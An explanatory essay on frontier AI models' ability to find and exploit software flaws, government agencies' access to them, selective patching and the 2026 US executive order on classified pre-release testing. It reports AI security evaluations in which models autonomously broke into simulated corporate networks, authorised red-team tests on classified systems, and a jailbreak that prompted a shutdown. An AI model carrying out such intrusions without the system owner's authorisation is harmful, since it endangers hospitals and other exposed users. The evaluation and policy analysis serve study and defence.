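# Government access to the hacking abilities of frontier AI models, and the ethics of patching selectively

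## Software flaws, patches and agencies that both attack and defend

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build. During 2026, these models became able to find software flaws and turn them into working attacks, in large numbers and with little human help. Their developers told government security agencies about this ability, and gave some agencies access to the models, before announcing it or releasing the models to the public.

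Some of those agencies both defend networks at home and break into networks abroad. When such an agency learns of a flaw in a program, it can tell the company that makes the program, which can then fix the flaw for everyone. Or the agency can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. It can also do something in between, which protects some people and leaves others vulnerable. Governments faced this choice long before AI, but AI models have increased the number of flaws found and shortened the time available to deal with them.

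### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or in a security method that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. In an invented example, a small company sells a program that 3,000 hospitals use to send each other X-ray images. In 2019 one of its programmers writes the part that opens incoming images and leaves out a check on their size. The program runs well and passes its tests, but a stranger who sends an image malformed in the right way can take over the computer that opens it.

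The hospitals are exposed from the day they install that version, but nobody notices the flaw for seven years, so it causes no harm in that time. To do harm, an attacker also needs an exploit, a program or procedure that makes use of the flaw. Writing a good one could take skilled people days or weeks, and they usually did not bother. Historically, attackers have exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an essay on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview.

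In March 2026 a researcher spots the missing check. The flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker either does not know of it or has not yet fixed it. The researcher could publish it at once, which would alert the hospitals and criminals at the same time, or sell it. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) observed that for serious flaws in open-source software, the financial incentives favour selling to brokers, criminals or governments over reporting.

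This researcher follows the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to the maker and publishing it once it is fixed or a set period has passed, often 90 days. Without the deadline, the maker could ignore the report indefinitely, and its customers would not know to complain. The period when only a few chosen people know about the flaw is called an embargo. Throughout it, the hospitals remain exposed to anyone who finds the same flaw independently or obtains the report. Each additional person told may help fix the flaw but may also leak it.

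In late May, 70 days after the report, the company releases a patch and a notice describing it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only those who install it. Everyone else is now in more danger than at any time so far, because anyone can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw. If the new version checks the size of an image and the old one does not, someone comparing them can quickly spot the flaw that the researcher took weeks to find.

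Hospitals that are slow to patch appear to have much less time than they once did before attackers exploit a disclosed flaw. IAPS reproduced figures from the tracking site Zero Day Clock showing that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. These figures cover about 3,500 flaws, all of which were exploited, so they do not describe the ordinary flaw that attackers ignore. If the site sorts flaws by date of disclosure, the last figure is also too low, because a flaw published in March 2026 and first attacked in August could not yet be counted. Even after a sizeable correction, the fall would still be large.

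Patch installation has not sped up to match. According to Just Security, patches are usually installed weeks to months after release. Industrial equipment is patched even more slowly. IAPS cited a 2024 survey by the security firm TXOne Networks, in which only 15% of 150 organisations applied patches at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and nearly half feared downtime.

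Suppose 1,500 of the hospitals install the patch within a month, 1,000 more install it by the autumn, and 500 never do, because the staff have no time or the scanner cannot go offline. Publishing the patch makes those 500 less safe, because only a handful of people knew of the flaw in April, whereas anyone could know of it by September. The usual defence of publishing, and a good one, is that silence would have left all 3,000 hospitals open to whoever found the flaw next. But it means that even ordinary good practice trades the safety of some users against that of others.

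### One flaw, two uses

A company that wants to fix a flaw in its hospital X-ray program and an attacker who wants to exploit it both need to know where the flaw is and what triggers it. Every hospital that uses the program is vulnerable until it installs a patch, which stops the exploit from working. A government that wants to read a foreign ministry's files through a flaw in a common program therefore has to leave the flaw in its own citizens' copies too, or find a way to protect those copies quietly.

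AI models can also be used for both attack and defence. As Just Security noted, the abilities that let Mythos Preview exploit flaws also let it find and patch them. This is the premise of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives access to selected organisations doing defensive work.

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) both attacks and defends computer systems. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*, the nominee to direct the agency named its two core missions as signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Signals intelligence is the collection of foreign communications and other electronic signals, and the NSA hacks to collect them. Rudd described the cybersecurity mission as protecting national security systems, meaning the government's military and intelligence networks, and the companies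 that supply the armed forces. He said that several agencies, including the NSA, help to protect other commercial networks, but that private owners have the primary responsibility for their own systems.

The 3,000 hospitals are therefore mostly outside the NSA's direct responsibility and closer to that of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for network defence. The NSA has the most to gain from keeping the X-ray flaw secret, but CISA would have to answer to the hospitals.

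There are good reasons to keep both missions in one agency. People who break codes know how codes fail. An agency that spies on foreign hackers learns what they are after and can warn the targets; Rudd listed this kind of threat intelligence among the NSA's services to defenders. The objection is that the officials who judge how urgently a flaw needs fixing work beside colleagues who would lose a tool if it were fixed. The NSA's director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks. Rudd defended that arrangement, saying that the two organisations share a "single, overlapping, and inseparable operating environment", but granted that a split might let each concentrate on its own mission.

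Britain's arrangement is similar. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending themselves, is part of the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the country's signals intelligence agency (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The NCSC has its own name and public face, but GCHQ is responsible for both signals intelligence and cyber defence.

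Neither country lets whoever finds a flaw decide whether to report it or keep it. In the United States, several agencies weigh that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

### Four ways to patch selectively

Selective patching means fixing a known flaw for some systems or users while knowingly leaving others exposed, or fixing some known flaws while knowingly leaving others open. The 500 hospitals that never installed the patch are in danger, but this isn't selective patching because nobody withheld it from them. The X-ray flaw could have gone differently in four ways.

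1. An agency keeps the flaw and fixes nothing. Say the NSA had found the missing check in 2024 and told nobody. All 3,000 hospitals would have stayed exposed, along with whichever foreign users interested the agency. This counts as selective because the same agency reports other flaws, and chooses which.
2. An agency fixes government systems privately. It has the military hospitals change a setting or block odd images, and does not tell the company. Soldiers' records are safe and everyone else's are not. The secret is also harder to keep, since every administrator who makes the change can wonder what it is for.
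3. A company fixes some products or customers first. The motive may be innocent: it can update the version on its own servers in an afternoon, while the one on twelve-year-old scanners takes months of work. It may also give big customers a head start. Either way, once the first fix is in circulation, it can point attackers to the same mistake in the products still waiting.
4. A company ships a fix without saying what it repairs. The size check goes out inside a routine update. Hospitals that install everything automatically gain protection before attackers have any hint. Hospitals that sort updates by urgency may leave this one for months, having no reason to hurry, and an attacker who compares versions can find the change anyway.

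A company that staggers or disguises a fix has at least written one, and its other customers may eventually get it. But if an agency keeps a flaw secret, or protects only government machines, the company does not know there is anything to repair. The exposure lasts until somebody else finds the flaw or the agency decides to disclose it.

### What the models can do

All of this was more or less manageable when finding a serious flaw took an expert weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in Britain's science and technology department, has produced the best public measurements of how far AI has changed that. It uses two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. In cyber ranges, the model must complete many linked steps across a simulated network and recover when one fails.

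AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level. According to Digital Today, an AISI report of April 30 gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an average of 71.4% on AISI's hardest tasks, ahead of Mythos at 68.6%.

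AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control equipment. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Neither range had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

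AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, the simulated network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no weak route planted for models to find. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run without human help: 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took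 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the conditions of the test. AISI ran the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls but no security team responding to the intrusion, so the result does not show whether a model could stay hidden on a live network. It was smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems and no real users. Because of a setup error, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no login credentials. Most of these conditions made the task easier. However, AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and the models had no internet access and fewer ways in than a larger network would offer.

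AISI also said the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical". OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human help, either develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems or, given only a general goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Zero Energy is good evidence that the models can plan new attacks, but weaker evidence about zero-days in real products, which are the flaws an agency would have to report or keep secret.

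AI models are finding many more software flaws than they did in 2024. That year, Google's Project Zero used an AI model to find a previously unknown flaw for the first time, and through most of 2025 AI models found such flaws only in ones and tens, according to IAPS. Claude Opus 4.6 found over 500 in open-source software after its release in February 2026. Anthropic put Mythos Preview's total in the thousands, counting only flaws of high or critical severity. Software makers' patching also suggests an increase. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

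Hacking ability also spreads quickly beyond the leading AI companies. The Decoder reported that models anyone can download trailed the best closed models by about seven months on AISI's test The Last Ones. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though a lower price doesn't mean that a run succeeds.

When Horne spoke on November 3, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovery. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, which suggests that attackers with AI have not needed zero-days so far. Familiar weaknesses include reused passwords and careless settings as well as old flaws with long-available patches, so the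 finding does not show how many of the victims were like the 500 hospitals.

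## What developers tell agencies, and what access they give

A company that has built a model capable of hacking can give a government agency four things: a description of what the model can do, access to the model, details of specific flaws the model has found, and staff to help run it.

An agency that has only a description of a model cannot use it to find flaws. An official who hears that a new model can spot mistakes like the missing size check in the X-ray program still does not know about that mistake. The official can, however, warn hospitals to expect more attacks, ask for a bigger budget, or ask for the model. An agency that hacks also learns that its own tools may lose their value. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) pointed out that agencies stockpile exploits for future use. A model that finds thousands of flaws for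 software makers will probably find some that those exploits depend on. Knowing this, the agency can use the exploits sooner, or report the flaws before they lose their value.

An agency with access to the model can search for vulnerabilities in any program it can get a copy of, whether the program runs on the agency's own machines or a foreign ministry's. The agency also sees the results before the software's maker does.

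An agency that is told about a specific flaw can protect its own machines the same day, or start writing an exploit, without using a model. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, described flaws in three pieces of software and said that the company had reported them to the maintainers, who had fixed them. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. The hash lets the company prove later that it had the text without revealing it now, so it gives an agency nothing to exploit. The press reports about Mythos and the NSA concern use of the model and staff, not lists of flaws, though in a separate case in 2026 the US government did receive private reports of weaknesses in encryption.

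Engineers at the company who have worked with a model for months can get much more out of it than a newcomer can. They know where it fails, how to set it up for a long search, and how to adapt it to tasks the company never advertised. They also see some of what the agency does with it, which makes it harder for the company to claim it didn't know how the model was being used.

### Briefings before the announcement

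Much of what the public knows about agencies and Mythos comes from people who spoke anonymously, but Anthropic itself said in its April 7, 2026 announcement that it had been in "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. An Anthropic official whom Nextgov/FCW did not name said the company had briefed senior officials across the government before any external release, and that its discussions had included CISA and CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models.

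Several of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos for weeks by April 7. If "external release" includes them, officials heard about the model in March at the latest. The public also learned of it in March, when Fortune reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had inadvertently exposed. The draft described the model as far ahead of any other in hacking ability, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. Nolan also cited an Axios report that Anthropic had privately warned top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the House Homeland Security Committee a closed briefing, CyberScoop reported.

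A person familiar with the thinking of several intelligence agencies told Nextgov/FCW that officials who heard about both uses of AI wanted secure code and also wanted to use AI to find network vulnerabilities. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, expected "a real equity conversation" to follow. Equities here are the competing government interests in a flaw. Adamski said the government must be able to defend at home against whatever it exploits abroad.

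### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws before others had similar tools. The announcement named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also mentioned more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them or say that any was a government agency.

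A single anonymous source told Axios later in April that the NSA was one of the unnamed members. Axios' *Scoop* cited two sources for the broader claim that the agency was using Mythos. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, counted the NSA among about 50 organisations with access. Tech Brew, citing the same newspaper, listed the Pentagon.

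Under official policy, neither agency should have been an Anthropic customer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* reports that the company signed a Pentagon contract in the summer of 2025 that held the department to Anthropic's ordinary usage policy. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to replace that policy with permission for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and the White House told all federal agencies to phase out its products. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it was using Mythos while the department argued in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

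The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, gave the official explanation in a speech in May. He said Anthropic would not be a vendor to the department, but Mythos was "sort of a different category", which the government would use to "find and patch your vulnerabilities" (MeriTalk). Reuters reported at the same time that the Pentagon was deploying the model through Glasswing while phasing out the company's other products (relayed by Business Today, 2026). The New York Times gave a more practical reason for the NSA's exception. According to The Decoder's summary, the intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on classified networks, but Mythos ran on older ones. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved the arrangement. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* added that the White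 House had approved $9 billion for classified data centres.

The government also helped decide who else got the model. In the spring the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 companies, according to the Wall Street Journal report. The programme had still grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by June.

CISA waited longest for access, although it was among the first to hear about the model. Axios' *Scoop* on CISA, again citing two anonymous sources, reported in April that the agency had no access. The reason is unclear. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like", but nobody has said publicly that this was why. CISA got full access in early June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, which cites a US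 official and a second person, both unnamed. The official added that the White House cyber office had still not set clear parameters for how CISA should use the model.

For about two months, an agency that hacks foreign networks could use Mythos to search for flaws, while CISA, which advises hospitals, banks and power plants, had only a briefing. CISA could receive findings from others, and Glasswing's corporate members were fixing products that hospitals use. But CISA could not choose a program that mattered to hospitals and search it with Mythos.

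The NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to the model through AISI, according to Axios. AISI is a research body that publishes its test results, but nobody has published what the intelligence agencies do with the model.

### Microsoft's software and the classified networks

The NSA first used Mythos on its own systems and then on Microsoft's products, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026). Bloomberg reported the Microsoft tests, citing unnamed officials. *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reported on May 1 that the agency compared Mythos with its other tools for finding flaws, and that Mythos's speed and efficiency impressed the testers. The officials did not reveal which flaws Mythos had found or whether the NSA had already known of any of them.

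Microsoft was running the same model on the same products. According to a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting in mid-May and company documents from that time, both reviewed by ProPublica, Mythos had found hundreds of flaws that Microsoft rated critical or important in products such as Microsoft 365 and Teams, and most still had no patch. Two teams that run the same model on the same program will probably find some of the same flaws, though Microsoft's engineers had the full source code and the NSA may not have. So in May the NSA probably knew of some serious flaws in software that American hospitals were using, and Microsoft probably knew of many of them too but had not yet fixed them. The NSA may have reported everything it found, or it may have kept some flaws for the weeks or months a patch would take, which it could have done without deciding to hide any from Microsoft permanently.

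The exercise on classified systems drew far more attention. On June 11 Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate banking hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and Cyber Command.

An anonymous US official then gave the Associated Press a milder version, carried in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on a test through Project Glasswing, and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time. The Economist's defence editor also wrote that an official had told him Warner had misunderstood Rudd. By this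 account the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's systems so that it can fix them, as Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* explained. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press.

Warner put his name to his account, but he was repeating a conversation. The official claimed to know about the test itself, but stayed anonymous and had an obvious interest in calming people down. The official's version is still easier to believe, because in AISI's first tests Mythos Preview usually failed to take over even a small, undefended network. But a red team that starts inside a network, with documents and passwords, could do much better, and neither account gives the testers' starting point or the number of systems.

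Even in the milder version, a flaw that Mythos found on classified networks may also exist on ordinary office computers, because those networks run a good deal of commercial software. If the NSA fixed it only on the classified side, other users of the software stayed exposed. Neither Warner nor the officials said whether any software maker heard about the results.

### Engineers inside the NSA

In early June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, attributes the claim to two people familiar with the arrangement, who expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* relayed that the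 engineers were helping to customise the model for "specialized applications", and that the sources did not know whether any of the engineers assisted in live operations.

The gap matters because Anthropic's employees would be taking part in an intelligence operation if they helped to break into a ministry. If they only set up a model on a classified network, their work might serve defence and attack equally, and they might never learn which it was used for.

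Statements from named sources support some of this, but not the part about offence. According to AI Spectrum India, Anthropic said when setting out its position in the Pentagon dispute that defence and intelligence agencies used its Claude models for "cyber operations", among other things. That term covers both attack and defence. Michael, the Pentagon official, publicly mentioned only finding and patching vulnerabilities. It would be surprising if the NSA had a model like Mythos and no interest in hacking with it. It is not publicly known whether the agency has used Mythos to break into anything.

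### Losing access in June

Later in June the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*. The administration issued it ten days after President Trump signed an executive order on vetting models before release. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

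Parts of the NSA were among those customers. Two unnamed people told Defense One that the agency's access to Mythos 5 had been cut back. One said some analysts learned of it on a Friday, and the other thought the agency might still have access to earlier versions under prior arrangements. The official who spoke to the Economist's editor gave a slightly different account, saying the NSA's red teams had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. Both accounts may be right if some parts of the agency used the model under their own contract and the red teams used it as Glasswing members.

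AISI lost access to models while it was evaluating them. Britain's access therefore depended on a decision in Washington as well as on Anthropic's goodwill.

More than 100 security experts and company leaders asked the administration to lift the order. They argued that Mythos models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", so the order took a tool from defenders while doing little to limit attackers. An agency that loses access to a model keeps whatever the model has already found, so in July the NSA could still report or use any flaws it had discovered in April and May.

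By October, Anthropic was offering a later model, Mythos 5.1, to security teams that passed its checks and moving Glasswing's members into a new "Specialized Access" tier. The company's notice does not mention government agencies.

### OpenAI and the other suppliers

OpenAI approached governments more widely. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that OpenAI was talking to federal, state and foreign government offices about deploying its competing model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, while the White House was still negotiating over Mythos. In May OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Michael said on the record that the government would use OpenAI's models as it used Mythos, to find and patch flaws. He also listed eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, that had agreed to deploy advanced AI on the Pentagon's classified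 networks.

Of the officials quoted by name, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, spoke most frankly about offence. He is responsible for bringing AI into offensive and defensive operations. He told Axios that the command was building systems that would let operators switch between models regardless of maker or country of origin, and gave an open-source Chinese model as an example. He ruled out letting a tool run with no human involved, and said that existing military rules on targets such as hospitals would apply. Those rules cover whom the military may attack, but not whether it should tell a software maker about the flaw it used.

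### What the terms allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as of November 2026, forbids using the company's models to discover or exploit vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation. It also forbids using them to break into networks or create malicious software. Taken literally, these rules would bar the NSA from using Mythos to enter a foreign ministry's network, since the ministry will not authorise it.

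The same policy lets Anthropic write different terms for some government customers if it judges the restrictions and safeguards in their contracts adequate. In December 2025, Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gave the example of allowing selected agencies to use the models to analyse foreign intelligence, while keeping the ban on "malicious cyber operations". Anthropic did not define "malicious", and an agency with legal authority to spy would be unlikely to accept that the word described its work. The page also applied only to models at a lower tier of the company's safety framework, so it probably does not show the terms for Mythos.

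Those terms are in contracts that nobody has published. The New York Times described the NSA's contract as it neared completion, and The Decoder summarised the report. One clause bars the model from processing Americans' data, and the phrase "any lawful use" is reportedly absent. The clause protects Americans from surveillance, but it would not obviously prevent the NSA from searching an American company's program for flaws, because a program's code is not personal data. Anthropic's public demands in its fight with the Pentagon concerned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, not offensive hacking abroad.

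Even the ordinary policy leaves an agency a good deal of room, because it permits security research on systems that the user owns or operates. Suppose the NSA installs the X-ray program on its own machine and has the model search it for flaws, and the model finds the missing size check. That looks like permitted research. If NSA staff then write an exploit by hand and use it to break into a clinic's system abroad without authorisation, they have not used Anthropic's model for the break-in.

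No publicly known term requires an agency to report a flaw that it finds with a developer's model. The hacking rules in Anthropic's policy forbid certain acts but do not cover what users do with the results of a permitted search. Glasswing's original terms even required partners to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic to object that confidentiality agreements were preventing members from sharing information about critical flaws (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). In May, about five weeks after the launch, Anthropic told partners that they could share findings with outsiders "at their own discretion", Babu reported for Reuters. A spokesperson said that the partners had asked for the confidentiality themselves. They had a decent reason, since a list of unpatched flaws is dangerous if it leaks. But partners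 still have no duty to report flaws, so if the NSA joined on the same terms as the companies, it can choose whether to report the flaws it finds.

Anthropic could try to write contracts that require an agency to report each flaw to the software's maker within a fixed period, unless the government's own equities process had decided otherwise. The company had some bargaining power while the NSA had no other strong model that would run on its classified chips. But the clause would be hard to enforce, because Anthropic relies on monitoring to enforce its ordinary policy and is unlikely to see much of what happens on a classified network unless its own engineers are present. The government would also object that weighing such choices is its job and not a supplier's. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic over two narrower limits. With eight other companies under agreement and Cyber Command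 able to switch models, a supplier that insisted on reporting could lose the work to one that did not.

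## Testing models before release, and keeping the results secret

An agency may want access to a model to test it rather than use it. Until June 2026, the main American office for this was CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Trump administration has renamed it twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

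### CAISI's agreements

CAISI tests an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Anthropic and OpenAI signed early agreements giving NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier companies. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements, and that it had renegotiated the older ones.

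NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the testing. Developers often hand over a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses to write an exploit gives testers little evidence of whether it can. CAISI can test on classified systems, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The developer may then improve its product but does not have to. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

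CAISI's position was shaky. In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website about the three new agreements without giving a reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### What the order sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had rejected an earlier version in May, hours before the planned signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three officials 60 days to set up a new testing system: the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Defense Secretary), acting through the NSA's director; and the Homeland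 Security Secretary, acting through CISA's director. The Commerce Secretary has only a consulting role, through the head of NIST, and the order does not name CAISI. The consulting role was a late addition, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the signed order with the May draft.

The officials had to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and a threshold past which a model is a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult CISA's director, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. Read strictly, the phrase may cover only where the threshold lies, but most commentators think the director also decides which models pass it. The law firm Ropes & Gray called it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency,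 rather than a civilian body such as NIST, in charge of evaluating commercial AI.

The government will share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of learning its model's result. Ropes & Gray pointed out that a developer also may not know beforehand whether its model is likely to pass, because the criteria are classified.

The officials also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can secure critical infrastructure.

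The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though many summaries describe them as a preview before public release. Suppose a company plans to give a new model to 50 partners on March 1, 2027, and to the public on April 1. The government could have it from January 30, 30 days before the partners and 61 days before the public. For most of February, government staff could use the model while the companies that make the software on hospital computers could not.

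The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said cutting this to 30 would let companies take part without delaying releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Thirty days is plenty of time to run existing tests. But AISI's hardest range took five months to build, so testers who find an unfamiliar ability in a new model probably won't have time to design a good test for it.

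The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners and no procedure for resolving disagreements between the company and the government. The White House had already blocked an expansion of Glasswing in the spring, so the order formalized influence that officials were already using. Ropes & Gray warned that the partner provision could create tiers of companies, with some getting the best models early. In *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the law firm Morrison Foerster saw the same provision as a reason for developers to join, since they could help shape the partner networks.

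Government access is also subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These matter to a company sharing a product worth billions of dollars, and also to the government, because, as the Congressional Research Service observed, a collection of sensitive model details on federal systems would attract attackers. The order leaves the specific terms to later negotiation.

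### What a company can refuse

The testing section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. A company can therefore decline to hand over its model, but it cannot stop the NSA from assessing the model. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that companies can decline the program but not "the label".

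The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses gentler wording, in which industry "may assess" its models against the benchmark. In practice, Koopman's point applies mainly to released models, because the NSA can test any model it can buy or download but can hardly run its benchmark on one that the developer keeps to itself. It could only guess at an unreleased model's abilities from leaks, briefings and earlier versions.

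Formally, the label brings only an invitation to share the model, which the company can decline. But the disclaimer limits only that section of the order, and the administration has other powers. Ten days after Trump signed, it used export controls to force Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. Any developer deciding whether to skip a voluntary review would remember that. In August, industry representatives saw a risk in releasing a model without the review, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which drew on American reports. No company is known to have suffered for declining, so The Next Web's description of the arrangement as a de facto gate goes a little far, but "voluntary" doesn't describe the pressure very well either.

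### The framework since August

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline, but it would not reveal the contents, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

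Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from unnamed people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios that a covered model must be closed (the developer keeps control of it), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework did not clearly define the last two requirements. The government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from several offices would take part in reviews. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Tests on an early version could miss abilities that later training adds.

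Some of this was already happening without a framework. Forlini reported that the government had worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

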